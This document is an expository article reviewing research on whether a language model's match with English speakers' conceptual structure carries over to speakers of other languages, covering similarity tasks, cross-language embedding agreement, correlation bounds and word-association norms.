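# Does a model's alignment with English speakers' concepts carry over to speakers of other languages?

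## What it means for conceptual alignment to transfer

The English word "fair" is hard to translate exactly. When an English-speaking child would say "that's not fair", a Swedish child says that something is not *rättvist*, but the noun *rättvisa* is also the ordinary Swedish word for justice. Annika Persson, who translated John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* into Swedish, therefore needed another word for "fairness" and translated the book's idea of "justice as fairness" as *rättvisa som skälighet*, roughly "justice as reasonableness". The German word *gerecht* also covers "just" and "equitable", and German speakers use the borrowed word *fair* alongside it. These examples come from Language Log's *No word for fair?*, a discussion that the linguist Mark Liberman opened in January 2009.

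Scholars disagree about how much such gaps matter. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka holds that "good" and "bad" are universal concepts while fairness is an Anglo one, according to *English*, a review of Wierzbicka's book in Australian Book Review. The economist Bart Wilson went further, claiming that "fair" has no one-to-one translation in any other language. Liberman was unconvinced, noting that "fair" itself has several senses ("a fair amount", "fair to poor"), and had seen no evidence that having the word changes how people behave. A Slovenian reader offered *pošten* as a near-perfect match. Wilson's own evidence came from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Average offers ranged from 26% to 48% of the sum across cultural settings, but also from 28% to 44% within the United States when experimenters changed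 the rules.

A language model may closely reproduce how English speakers use "fair", including which words they connect with it, which things they group under it, and which offers they would call unfair. The question is what we can infer from this about the model's alignment with speakers of Swedish, Mandarin or Igbo.

A group's conceptual structure is the pattern of associations and similarities among its concepts. A model has conceptual alignment with a particular group to the degree that its pattern matches the group's. (In AI research, "alignment" more often means training a model to behave well.) Alignment transfers when a model that matches one language community, the people who share a language, also matches another to some stated degree. The doubtful cases are mostly value-laden concepts such as "fair", "immoral" or "dignity", where a speaker who uses the word also expresses approval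 or disapproval.

### Measuring conceptual structure

Nobody can observe a conceptual structure directly, so psychologists reconstruct it from many small choices. In the odd-one-out task a person sees three things, say a lion, a banjo and a car, and picks the one that fits least. Picking the lion counts as a vote that the banjo and the car belong together. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, gathered 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 online workers, who looked at photographs of 1,854 objects representative of American English vocabulary. An algorithm then gives every object a list of numbers and computes the similarity *s* of two objects from their lists. It adjusts the numbers until they best predict the choices, on the assumption that people keep objects *i* and *j* together, out of *i*, *j* and *k*, with probability

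e^s(i,j) / (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k)).

The outcome is a kind of map, with 66 dimensions in this case, on which similar objects lie near each other.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) drew comparable maps for 77 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers asked each model about 35,000 questions about 128 of the objects, each asking which of two items was more similar to a third. The procedure differed slightly from the human one. The models were given words instead of photographs, and had to choose the closest match instead of the odd one out. The researchers checked that the two framings give comparable structures. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's map to match the human map as closely as possible (a Procrustes fit) and recorded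 R², the share of the variation in the human map that the model's map accounts for.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.42 after its full training and 0.36 before the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, was the best predictor of a high score. General ability was a weaker predictor, and some open models with much lower benchmark scores beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the team had included as an approximate upper limit. Words with several meanings matched less well than others, so "fair" may match less well too. The team found much the same predictors when it repeated the analysis on 213 emotion words, so the method is not limited to concrete nouns such as "lion" and "banjo".

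The study is only a starting point for understanding transfer. It has one human reference map, and model developers document their training data so poorly that the team could not assess what the mix of languages contributed.

A score of 0.42 is also hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is how much people agree with each other. In Hebart and colleagues' data, people disagreed enough that no general prediction could be right more than about 68% of the time, and guessing would be right 33% of the time. Their map predicted new choices correctly 64% of the time, which is close to that limit but would look poor against 100%. Even the same person, shown the same three pictures again within a few minutes, repeated their choice only about 86% of the time.

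A second baseline is the agreement between two communities. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, compared data on 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians. Dutch-speaking Belgian students had listed features of each concept. One group of Americans judged triplets in English, and another rated pairs for similarity. Measured as the proportion of variation they shared, the Dutch feature lists agreed with the American triplets at 0.96 and with the American ratings at 0.84, while the two American datasets agreed with each other at only 0.72. The choice of task therefore made more difference than the change of language and country, and the two effects can't be separated in a study that changes both at once. These figures probably overstate cross-language agreement in general, because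 tools differ so much from reptiles and amphibians that anyone who separates living from non-living things gets most of the structure right.

The same team found that GPT-3, now a very old model, gave less consistent structures from task to task than people did. A model can also give about the right answer to each question and still arrange the concepts differently. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's judgments of individual sentences followed human judgments fairly closely, but the pattern of similarities among the sentences matched less well. That match was also weaker than the match between two groups of people.

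### Languages, countries and cultures

A language community can span several countries and cultures, and a country can contain several language communities. Belgium has speakers of Dutch and of French, and English speakers in Lagos, Delhi and Dublin differ in many ways. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) objects on these grounds to evaluations that use language as a proxy for culture. Most large surveys sample people by country, while models learn from text that is sorted by language, if at all, so comparing a model with survey results often means comparing different groups.

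Researchers also mean different things by testing a model for another community. One method is to change the prompt language. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses parallel sets of short-answer instructions in English, Chinese and Spanish. If the answers change, the prompt language affects them, but they may not be any closer to the answers that speakers of that language would give.

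Cultural prompting tells the model to answer as someone from a named country, and the language can stay the same. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested this on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, using a standard survey of cultural values. When the prompt named no culture, most of the models' answers were closest to those of the United States. Naming one moved seven of the eight models closer to the target, though Japan and China remained difficult to match, even for the two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) combines the methods by varying both the language and the persona for eight models.

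Answers to either kind of prompt measure alignment only when they are compared with data from real speakers. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) made this comparison for Mandarin in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*. Twenty native speakers and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from spoken stories on ten dimensions such as space, time and emotion. The later models came closer to the human pattern overall, but the match on emotion and animacy did not reliably improve from the weaker models to the stronger. Across the study, people and models diverged most on animacy, emotion and socialness. Value words depend on these dimensions, so models may match Mandarin speakers less well on those words. But the study had no English-speaking group, and the shortfall may have nothing to do with Mandarin.

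What transfer means also depends on what is supposed to carry over. It could be associations, such as whether a model places *rättvis* near the Swedish words for justice, as Swedes do. It could be knowledge of local norms, such as what share of a windfall people in a given town would find insulting. Or it could be the judgment itself, meaning which offer the model calls fair when nobody has told it whose standard to use. Fluency guarantees none of these. *MSQA* (2026), which tested 21 models on 1,064 questions written natively in 11 language groups, found that models can perform well across languages and still have large gaps in cultural knowledge.

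A model's judgments can also fail to reflect its knowledge. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on situations governed by national norms. Given only the country, the models picked the right option in 76% to 87% of multiple-choice items, but their free answers fitted the norm in only 58% to 75% of cases. With no country or other cultural cue, free answers fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries better than those of the other countries by 22 to 26 points. Naming the country cut that gap to between 7 and 9 points. The models evidently had much of the knowledge but did not use it by default, and tests that always name the country will miss this.

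### Why a match does not pass from one group to the next

If a model matches English speakers well, and English speakers match Swedish speakers well, it doesn't follow that the model matches Swedish speakers to any particular degree. Assuming that it does is a common mistake. In *The Transitivity Misconception of Pearson's Correlation Coefficient* (2009), a study of 279 university students, almost half made it.

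To see what does follow, take every pair of concepts on a list (128 objects make 8,128 pairs) and write down three similarity scores for each pair: the model's, the English speakers' and the second group's. Call the correlation between the model and the English speakers *a*. Call the correlation between the English speakers and the second group *b*; this is cross-language agreement, which involves no model and which researchers have estimated for 41 languages. The unknown is *c*, the correlation between the model and the second group. It must lie in the range

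ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

*when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a short proof. Rescale each set of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, and write E for the English speakers' scores. The model's scores then split into a part that follows E and a remainder U, as aE + √(1 − a²)·U. The second group's scores split in the same way into bE + √(1 − b²)·V. Neither U nor V correlates with E, so multiplying the two expressions and averaging leaves

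c = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × (correlation of U and V).

The last factor can be anything from −1 to 1, which gives the range, and both ends of it are possible.

If a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, which most social scientists would regard as strong correlations, the product and the square root are both 0.48, so *c* can be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. The model may match the second group better than it matches English speakers, or not at all. If a = b = 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the margin is 0.19, so *c* lies between 0.62 and 1. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) explains this geometrically. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and the angle between the first and third directions can be no larger than the sum of the other two angles. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so the first and third directions are at most about 52 degrees apart, and the cosine of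 52 degrees is about 0.62. For correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the angles add up to exactly 90 degrees, which has a cosine of zero, so *c* can be as low as 0.

When *a* and *b* are equal, both must exceed about 0.71 for the range to exclude zero. Llama's 0.42 is an R², but its square root, about 0.65, gives a rough estimate of a real model's correlation. Even if a second community's correlation with the human reference map were 0.9, the model's correlation with that community could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.92.

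U is what is peculiar to the model once its resemblance to English speakers is removed, and V is what is peculiar to the second group. If the model has learned nothing separate about that group, there is no reason to expect U and V to line up, so the best guess for *c* is ab, the middle of the range. The LessWrong post proves a version of this, showing that the average is exactly ab for directions chosen at random, subject to the two known correlations. For example, two correlations of 0.3 give an expected *c* of only 0.09.

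A model that has learned something about the second group should do better than ab, and partial correlation tests for that. It is simply the correlation of U and V, which one gets by solving the equation above:

(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Suppose that a = 0.8, b = 0.6, and the model correlates 0.60 with Swedish speakers. The partial correlation is then 0.12 / 0.48, or 0.25, so the model shares something with Swedish speakers that English speakers do not account for. If the model's correlation with Swedish speakers were 0.48, the partial correlation would be zero. If it were 0.36, the partial correlation would be −0.25, and where the model differed from English speakers, it would tend to differ in the opposite direction from Swedish speakers. A positive value does not show where the extra match comes from. It might come from Swedish text or from facts about the world that the English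 sample missed.

### What noisy measurements do

All of this assumes exact measurements, but human data are never exact. If the same community would give somewhat different scores in a second round of judgments, the data are not fully reliable, and every correlation that uses them shrinks. Charles Spearman's formula, quoted in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, estimates the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An observed correlation of 0.60 with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 becomes 0.80. However, the correction can be very imprecise. In a simulation reported in the same paper, where the true correlation was 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

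Unreliable data lower the observed correlation, which can easily be mistaken for a failure of transfer. Suppose a model's true correlation is 0.8 with both English speakers and speakers of another language. Hundreds of people supplied the English data, which have a reliability of 0.9, but only a handful supplied the other data, which have a reliability of 0.5. If the model's scores are perfectly reliable, the observed correlations will be about 0.76 for English and 0.57 for the other language.

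Noise in the English data biases partial correlation in the other direction, which is a more awkward problem because it can create evidence of learning where there was none. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed that when researchers control for something they have measured imperfectly, they often find spurious leftover effects, and that large samples make these more frequent. For example, a model that knows only English usage might have true values of *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.48, and therefore a partial correlation of zero. If the English data have a reliability of 0.7 and the rest are exact, the observed *a* and *b* fall to 0.67 and 0.50, *c* stays at 0.48, and the partial correlation rises to about 0.22.

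A usable test of transfer therefore has to measure how much speakers agree within each community and between communities, using the same concepts and the same task. A model's correlation of 0.57 with Swedish speakers may be as high as their agreement with each other allows, or only as high as an English speaker would reach. Questionnaires also need measurement equivalence, meaning that the questions measure the same thing in each group.

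## Word meanings compared across 41 languages

If a model matched English speakers perfectly, *a* would be 1 and the square root in the formula for *c* would be zero. The model would then match every other community exactly as well as English speakers do, so its match would depend only on *b*, the agreement between languages. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) estimated *b*, which they call "semantic alignment", for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages by comparing texts written in each language.

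The estimates bear on an old dispute between universalists and relativists. Universalists hold that people form concepts such as "dog", "river" or "sad" independently of language, because they share the same senses and much of the same world, and that words are labels for these existing concepts. Relativists hold that speakers build up the categories in their vocabulary over generations, and that children acquire these categories by learning the words. Both expect some languages to lack equivalents for words such as "kangaroo" and "fjord", but they disagree about common words that any dictionary can translate. Universalists expect these words to mean nearly the same thing everywhere, with closer agreement on concrete words than abstract ones, and expect any remaining differences to be random. Relativists expect even "branch" and "move" to differ in meaning, but less so between communities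 with similar cultures, a common history or neighbouring territories.

### How the comparison works

Asking speakers of 41 languages about a thousand words each would take a huge amount of work, so Thompson and colleagues used word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word by the contexts in which people use it. A program reads a large body of text and adjusts each word's numbers until it can use them to predict the surrounding words well. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the words are unrelated. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *From Text to Thought* with "freedom", which might lie closest to "autonomy" and fairly close to "choice" and "liberty".

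The embeddings in the main analysis came from Wikipedia, with a separate set for each language. The numbers for an English word and a French word therefore can't be compared directly, because each program run arrives at its own arbitrary axes. Only the pattern of similarities within each language can be compared. For each concept and each pair of languages, the procedure has five steps:

1. Find the 100 words closest to the concept's word in the first language, using only words that a multilingual word list can translate into the second.
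2. Translate those neighbours into the second language.
3. Measure how similar each translated neighbour is to the second language's word for the concept.
4. Correlate the two series of similarities.
5. Repeat the procedure starting from the second language, and average the two correlations.

The result is a separate *b* for each word and each pair of languages. Karidi, Grossman and Abend (2024), in *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment*, who later re-tested the method, give it as a formula. In slightly simplified notation it is

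b = ½ (r₁₂ + r₂₁), where r₁₂ = correlation of cos(v₁, nᵢ) with cos(v₂, nᵢ′).

Here v₁ and v₂ are the embeddings of the two translation equivalents, nᵢ is a neighbour in the first language, and nᵢ′ is its translation. The term r₂₁ is computed the same way in the opposite direction.

The pair "beautiful" and *beau* shows how agreement can fail. The closest English neighbours of "beautiful" include "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). Their French translations, *multicolore* (0.22), *aimer* (0.32) and *fin* (0.20), are all further from *beau*. A uniform drop in similarity would not affect the correlation. For example, most Danish weekdays are about 0.1 further from *tirsdag* than English weekdays are from "Tuesday", and the two words still agree very well. With *beau*, the order also changes, because *aimer* is much closer to it than *multicolore* is. For these three neighbours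 alone, the correlation would be only about 0.16.

The mismatch is more striking from the French side. The nearest neighbours of *beau* include *frère*, *père*, *fils* and *oncle* (brother, father, son and uncle), and "brother" is 0.42 further from "beautiful" than *frère* is from *beau*. This is probably because French uses *beau* in terms for relatives by marriage, such as *beau-frère* (brother-in-law). A dictionary would still correctly translate *beau* as "beautiful".

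### How much languages agree

Thompson and colleagues scored how closely word meanings match in 781 pairs of languages from ten language families. Words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives matched best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. Most other words scored much lower: 0.42 for "food", 0.38 for "wind", 0.37 for "dog", 0.32 for "sad", 0.28 for "water", 0.14 for "move", and 0.12 for both "feather" and "branch".

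As a baseline, the researchers compared English with itself by running the same procedure on two sets of English embeddings trained on different collections of text. The scores averaged only 0.53, ranging from 0 for "rustle" to 0.98 for "thirty". The score of 0.37 for "dog" is therefore fairly high, while the score for "feather" is far below the average.

According to Thompson and colleagues, the words that agree best across languages belong to tightly organised systems. These words are not especially concrete. Gender and generation are enough to sort most close relatives, and the relation between five and ten is the same in every community that counts in tens. Even among these words, small irregularities lower the agreement scores. Hungarian *hét* means both "seven" and "week", and French builds 80 as four twenties. For numbers of 50 and above, agreement was lower between languages that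 build their number words differently.

Value words don't belong to such a system. The study sorted its concepts into 21 domains, and "emotions and values" ranked fifteenth for agreement, just below "social and political relations". Kučera and Mehl (2022), in *Beyond English*, a review of text analysis in psychology, give "praise" as an example from this group with weaker agreement. They also note that such differences occur within a language. In online writing, "human" is more closely associated with human rights in Australia and with life and love in the United States.

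A low score could reflect a poor method instead of a real difference in meaning, so Thompson and colleagues checked the scores against data from people. Bilingual ratings of how similar two translation equivalents are correlated with the scores at 0.33 for 201 Dutch–English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs. The researchers also used the names that speakers of six European languages gave to 750 pictures, assuming that people name a thing less consistently when its word agrees poorly across languages. That correlation was only 0.17. The scores measure something real, but they are a rough guide to any single word. When the researchers averaged the Dutch–English data within 15 domains, the correlation rose to 0.60.

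Karidi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using 16 languages and several versions of the method, some with newer embeddings that change a word's numbers depending on the sentence. Scores for single words correlated at only about 0.5 between versions, while scores for whole domains correlated at up to 0.93. The ranking of domains is therefore much more trustworthy than the score of 0.32 for "sad". Individual words can still be informative. The word for "pig" agreed less well between English and Arabic than between English and German. Its neighbours in English and German included "butter" and "salt", but in Arabic they were all animals, perhaps because Islam forbids pork.

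The strongest evidence for relativism in Thompson and colleagues' study is that languages spoken by more culturally similar societies had more similar word meanings. The team measured cultural similarity using 92 non-linguistic traits, in areas such as subsistence, marriage and political organisation. The relationship held after they controlled for geographical distance and language history, and random noise would not produce such a pattern. Together, the three factors accounted for about 36% of the variation in agreement between languages. The link with culture was clearest for food and drink (a correlation of 0.29) but too weak to distinguish from chance for emotion words. The study therefore gives no good reason to assume that a model aligned with English speakers does better on emotion words in communities culturally similar to English-speaking ones.

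### Do abstract words vary more?

Thompson and colleagues found no relationship between a word's concreteness and its cross-language agreement, which counts against the universalist view. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found a strong positive relationship. They sorted 10,000 English words into ten equal groups by people's ratings of how concrete they were, then translated them by machine into 35 languages. For each group, they used each language's Wikipedia embeddings to compute the similarity of every pair of words, and correlated these similarities between languages. Across the ten groups, concreteness and agreement between languages had a correlation of 0.82.

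Lewis and colleagues then repeated the analysis without translation. They used 38,500 essays written for the TOEFL English test by learners with 35 different native languages, and trained separate embeddings for each native language. Concrete words again agreed better, with a correlation of 0.78. The learners seem to have carried associations from their native languages into English, which the researchers call a "semantic accent".

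Lewis and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier study to two differences in method. First, Thompson and colleagues used basic dictionary vocabulary from 21 domains, while Lewis and colleagues drew words from the whole range of concreteness. An effect of abstractness is hard to detect in a list with few very abstract words. Second, Thompson and colleagues compared each word only with its 100 nearest neighbours, while Lewis and colleagues compared words both near and far in meaning. When Lewis and colleagues repeated the earlier analysis, they found a small relationship with concreteness, which grew when they used their larger set of words and all the comparisons.

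The choice of comparisons probably matters because agreement is easy when words are far apart in meaning. In any language a dog resembles a wolf more than a spoon, and the tools and reptiles in Suresh and colleagues' data are just as easy to tell apart. Groups of concrete words contain more of these easy contrasts than groups of abstract words, which raises their correlation. Comparing a word only with its nearest neighbours removes most of the easy contrasts for both kinds of word. Karidi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They kept the basic word list and the 100 neighbours, and found almost no relationship with concreteness for single words and at most a weak one for domains.

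Machine translation may have added to the effect. Abstract words often have several senses, and a program translating "fair" without a sentence around it may return the word for a fairground. But the essays involved no translation and gave nearly the same result, so translation errors can't be the whole explanation.

The two studies differ less on value words than they first appear to. The "emotions and values" domain ranked low even though concreteness had no general effect, and Lewis and colleagues name "injustice" and "democracy" as typical of the abstract meanings they expected to vary most. They also found that relations between words were more similar across languages within a cluster of related words, such as foods or religious terms, than between clusters. This could affect value words of any kind. For example, English and another language may group much the same words around justice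 but differ in how closely they connect justice with family, religion or illness.

### How agreement depends on the reference words

Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, show how much the measured agreement between languages depends on which words a word is compared with. They used nearly the same word list and embeddings for 53 languages, described each word by its similarity to a fixed set of reference words, and then changed the set. One version used 122 words grouped into 13 dimensions that brain researchers have linked to processing meaning, including colour, taste, time, emotion and social life. They reported average agreement as Fisher's *z*, a slightly stretched scale, and the table converts these values back to ordinary correlations.

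| Reference words | Average agreement between languages |
|---|---|
| 13 dimensions from brain research | 0.56 |
| All other words on the list | 0.40 |
| 100 words that people often use to describe things | 0.34 |
| The word's 100 nearest neighbours | 0.32 |

Agreement for the same languages and embeddings is 0.32 or 0.56, depending on how it is measured. Part of the gain might come from using fewer, averaged dimensions, so Fu and colleagues compared the brain-based set with 10,000 random sets of 13 dimensions, and it outperformed nearly all of them. But averaging discards detail. For instance, it combines a word's similarities to "happy", "sad" and "angry" into a single number for emotion. A word can therefore have similar emotional and social scores in two languages even if it carries a different emotion in each and expresses approval in only one, and these are the differences that matter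 most for a value word.

In the study, 253 native speakers of eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and English, also rated 207 basic words on the same 13 dimensions. About 66% of the variation in the ratings was common to all participants and only about 4% was specific to a language. The rest was due to individual differences and error.

This is good evidence that people share a broad framework of meaning, but it doesn't show that translation equivalents mean the same in detail. Much of the shared variation must come from obvious contrasts, such as "red" having more to do with colour than "to think" does. The team also excluded 19 people whose ratings correlated below 0.5 with the average for their own language, although including them gave similar results.

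Fu and colleagues differ from Thompson and colleagues on what explains the remaining variation. In Fu and colleagues' main analysis, similarity of climate predicted similarity of meaning better than culture did, and culture had no clear effect of its own after they controlled for climate, distance and language history. Culture did have an effect when they used embeddings trained partly on film and television subtitles. It seems fairly clear that meanings differ systematically between languages, but much less clear why.

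### Words that cover two concepts

Dictionaries provide a different kind of evidence, because they show when a language uses the same word for two concepts. Linguists call this colexification. Some Austronesian languages, for example, have one word for "pity" and "love". If many unrelated languages colexify a pair of concepts, people probably find the two similar.

The psychologist Joshua Jackson and colleagues applied this idea to 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019). The patterns differed between language families, but were more similar in families that were geographically closer. According to Kučera and Mehl's summary, English speakers connect "anger" mainly with wrath and rage. "Anger" is closer to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, and closer to pride in the Austronesian family,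 which stretches from Madagascar to the Pacific. "Fear" is more closely linked to grief and regret in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia than it is elsewhere.

Jackson and colleagues also found that every language family separated emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they arouse the body. A model that had learned only the English pattern would therefore correctly treat "anger" as unpleasant and agitated in almost any language, but it could still be wrong about whether anger is closer to envy or to pride. These patterns describe whole families, and a given Austronesian language may not follow its family's pattern.

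The best-known universalist result also comes from words with more than one meaning. In *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2016) looked up 22 concepts from nature, such as SUN, STONE and LAKE, in dictionaries of 81 languages chosen to represent the world's diversity, then translated the words back. In Lakhota, a language of the American plains, *wí* means both "sun" and "moon", which links the two concepts. In Japanese, "sun" is linked to "divinity" and "time". Together, the links formed three clusters, one around water, one around stone and mountains, and a looser one containing earth, sky and units of time.

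To test whether this structure is universal, Youn and colleagues grouped the languages by geography, climate, terrain and whether they had a written literature, then drew a tree of concepts for each group. The trees resembled each other far more than trees with shuffled concepts did. With rare exceptions, they also differed no more than trees from random groups of languages, so the team found no detectable effect of culture or environment. They concluded that conceptual structure in this area is largely universal.

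Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists, particularly with so noisy a measure. In the 2015 preprint, for example, Youn and colleagues compared the trees of concepts for the Americas and Oceania by checking which two of any three concepts were grouped together. The two trees differed on 56% of these triplets, and shuffled trees would differ on about 67%. The shared structure is real, but the trees still differ a lot, and those for random groups of languages differ about as much. The published version rightly claims only that any effects of culture and environment are too weak to establish with these data.

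Thompson and colleagues also found no significant link with cultural similarity when they measured agreement by colexification. But their own measure predicted human judgments better, explaining 6.5 times as much of the variation in the Dutch–English ratings. A dictionary lists a word's senses but not how often people use each one, so two words with the same senses can differ a good deal in everyday use. Lewis and colleagues re-examined Youn and colleagues' 22 concepts with embeddings and found moderate differences between languages. For 20 of the 22, languages spoken closer together agreed more.

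Both results can be right, because which concepts tend to share a word is a separate question from how people use the word. Universalist research continues, and Liang, Xu and Ran (2024), in *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network*, mapped the senses of 60 basic words in 61 languages and interpreted the links as a shared cognitive network. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) attributes many common properties of word meaning to pressures for words to be easy to learn and efficient for communication. On that account, languages can converge even if the concepts are not innate.

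### What a perfect match with English would be worth

If a model reproduced the English pattern exactly and applied it to every language, its scores against other language communities would be roughly 0.37 for "dog", 0.32 for "sad" and 0.12 for "feather". These are the published averages over all pairs of languages, not only those with English. If the English–English score of 0.53 is a fair guide to reliability in every language, correcting for noise with Spearman's formula raises them to about 0.70, 0.60 and 0.23. The corrected scores are rough estimates, because reliability varies greatly from word to word and is probably lower in languages with less text.

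Such a model could improve on these figures only by matching English less closely. If *a* fell to 0.9 and *b* were 0.6, *c* could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89.

A multilingual model could also use different patterns for different languages. It could treat "beautiful" as English speakers do and *beau* as French speakers do, so its score in English would not limit its score in French. French text evidently contains the necessary information, since a simple program trained on French Wikipedia placed *beau* close to the words for male relatives. Whether current models keep such differences or blur them would have to be tested separately.

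All the figures from embeddings describe texts, and people know a good deal that they seldom write down. Thompson and colleagues point out that an embedding of "dog" reflects people's experience of dogs only as far as they write about it. They consider their estimates of the differences between languages conservative, because unwritten differences would lower agreement further. But unwritten similarities would raise it, and two communities may know the same things about feathers while their encyclopedias mention feathers in different contexts. Wikipedia is also an unusual sample of a language, with many articles on battles and football clubs and few everyday conversations. The main results held up when Thompson and colleagues used subtitles instead, so they are unlikely to be specific to encyclopedias. Still, neither source records what comes to mind when a person hears a word. Researchers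 can find that out only by asking people, for instance with free association tests.

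## Word associations of models against English and Chinese speakers

A free association, the first word that comes to mind in response to another, can reflect a word's meaning, a fact about the world or local life. Siew (2025), in *What is the Value of Human Word Associations*, illustrates this with "pineapple", which may bring to mind "fruit", "yellow", "Hawaii", "SpongeBob" or, in Southeast Asia, "tart", after a popular snack.

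The best-known collection of word associations is the Small World of Words, an online project that gathers them in 20 languages. A volunteer sees a cue word, types the first three words it brings to mind, and repeats this for at least a dozen more cues. The English data took almost eight years to collect. More than 90,000 people took part, and about 100 responded to each of some 12,000 cues. Psychologists call such tables of responses "norms". *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) added 5,877 German cues with 55 respondents each.

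Word association norms contain information that text lacks. Aeschbach and colleagues used several methods to predict German speakers' judgments of how closely related pairs of words are. Predictions from the best version of the association data correlated with these judgments at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.52 and 0.49 for two sets of text embeddings built from far more data. Text embeddings were better at predicting some other properties, such as how concrete people find a word.

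The volunteers were not representative of German speakers. About 71% were women, and 65% of those who stated their education had a higher-education degree, compared with about a third of adults in Germany. They came from several countries, and about 15% gave the German of Switzerland or Liechtenstein as their native language.

### Similar networks, different associations

Aeschbach and colleagues compared German with English, Dutch, Mandarin and the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay. For each language, they built a network that links every cue to the other cues people gave in response to it. To make the networks the same size, they kept the 5,877 cues that people in each language mentioned most often, with 55 respondents per cue.

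The five networks have a similar structure. The number of links ranges from about 242,000 in German to 312,000 in English. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a word are also linked to each other, is between 0.11 and 0.14, compared with 0.01 for a random network the size of the German one. The paths between words are also short, and this combination of high clustering and short paths makes all five "small-world" networks. Aeschbach and colleagues take this as a sign of a strong universal component in how people organise words.

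But a network's shape doesn't depend on which words are in it. If the 5,877 words in the English network were shuffled among its positions, "dog" might lead to "invoice" and "Tuesday", but the number of links, the clustering and the path lengths would stay the same. A model's network could likewise have the same shape as a human one even if nobody shared the model's associations. Each network also contains the most common words of its own language, rather than cues matched by translation. The similarity in shape between languages is therefore some evidence about human memory, but almost none about conceptual alignment.

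Comparing the most frequent responses comes closer to comparing content. "Money" is among the top ten in German, English, Dutch, Spanish, Slovene and Mandarin, and "water" in all of these but Slovene. "Love" is in the top ten in all but Dutch and Mandarin, and only the Mandarin list includes "cute", "teacher" and "friend". These totals still don't show which cues bring a word to mind. Speakers of two languages could mention money equally often, but one group might do so when thinking of work and the other when thinking of weddings.

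### How models match the English norms

Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, gave three models nearly the same task as the English-speaking volunteers. They asked each model for three associations to every cue and repeated the request 100 times, so that each repetition stood in for one person. People produced 116,640 different responses in all, compared with 105,367 for Llama 3.1 8B, 41,369 for Mistral 7B and 15,275 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

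Llama's responses seem about as varied as people's, but their content is less humanlike. Abramski and colleagues built a network for people and one for each model, dropping links that occurred only once and words missing from a standard dictionary database. They then compared the links among the words that both networks contained.

| Model | Model's links missing from the human network | Human links missing from the model's network |
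|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 84% |

Most of Haiku's associations also appeared in the human network, but Haiku missed the great majority of human associations. Llama made many more associations than Haiku, and four out of five of them were absent from the human network.

Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, measured the two properties separately on 490 English cues. Variety is simply the number of different first responses to a cue. Typicality depends on how many people gave the same response:

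typicality = (share of people who gave the response − average share) / standard deviation of the shares.

The average and standard deviation cover all the different responses people gave to that cue. Suppose people gave five responses, with shares of 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%. The average share is 20% and the standard deviation is about 21 points, so the most common response scores about 1.9 and a response nobody gave scores about −1. People score about 1.0 on average, because many of them gave one of the rarer responses. A model that always gives the most common response scores about 1.9, so it rates as more typical than the average person.

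Qwen2.5 32B, the largest of the three models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, gave more typical responses than people did (average typicality 2.56, against 1.67) but far fewer different first responses per cue (1.4, against 38.4). After "beach", 47% of people wrote "sand", while Qwen wrote it every time. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical person who answers a hundred times. The two smaller models varied more, with Llama 3.1 8B giving 6.8 different first responses per cue and Mistral 7B giving 14.5.

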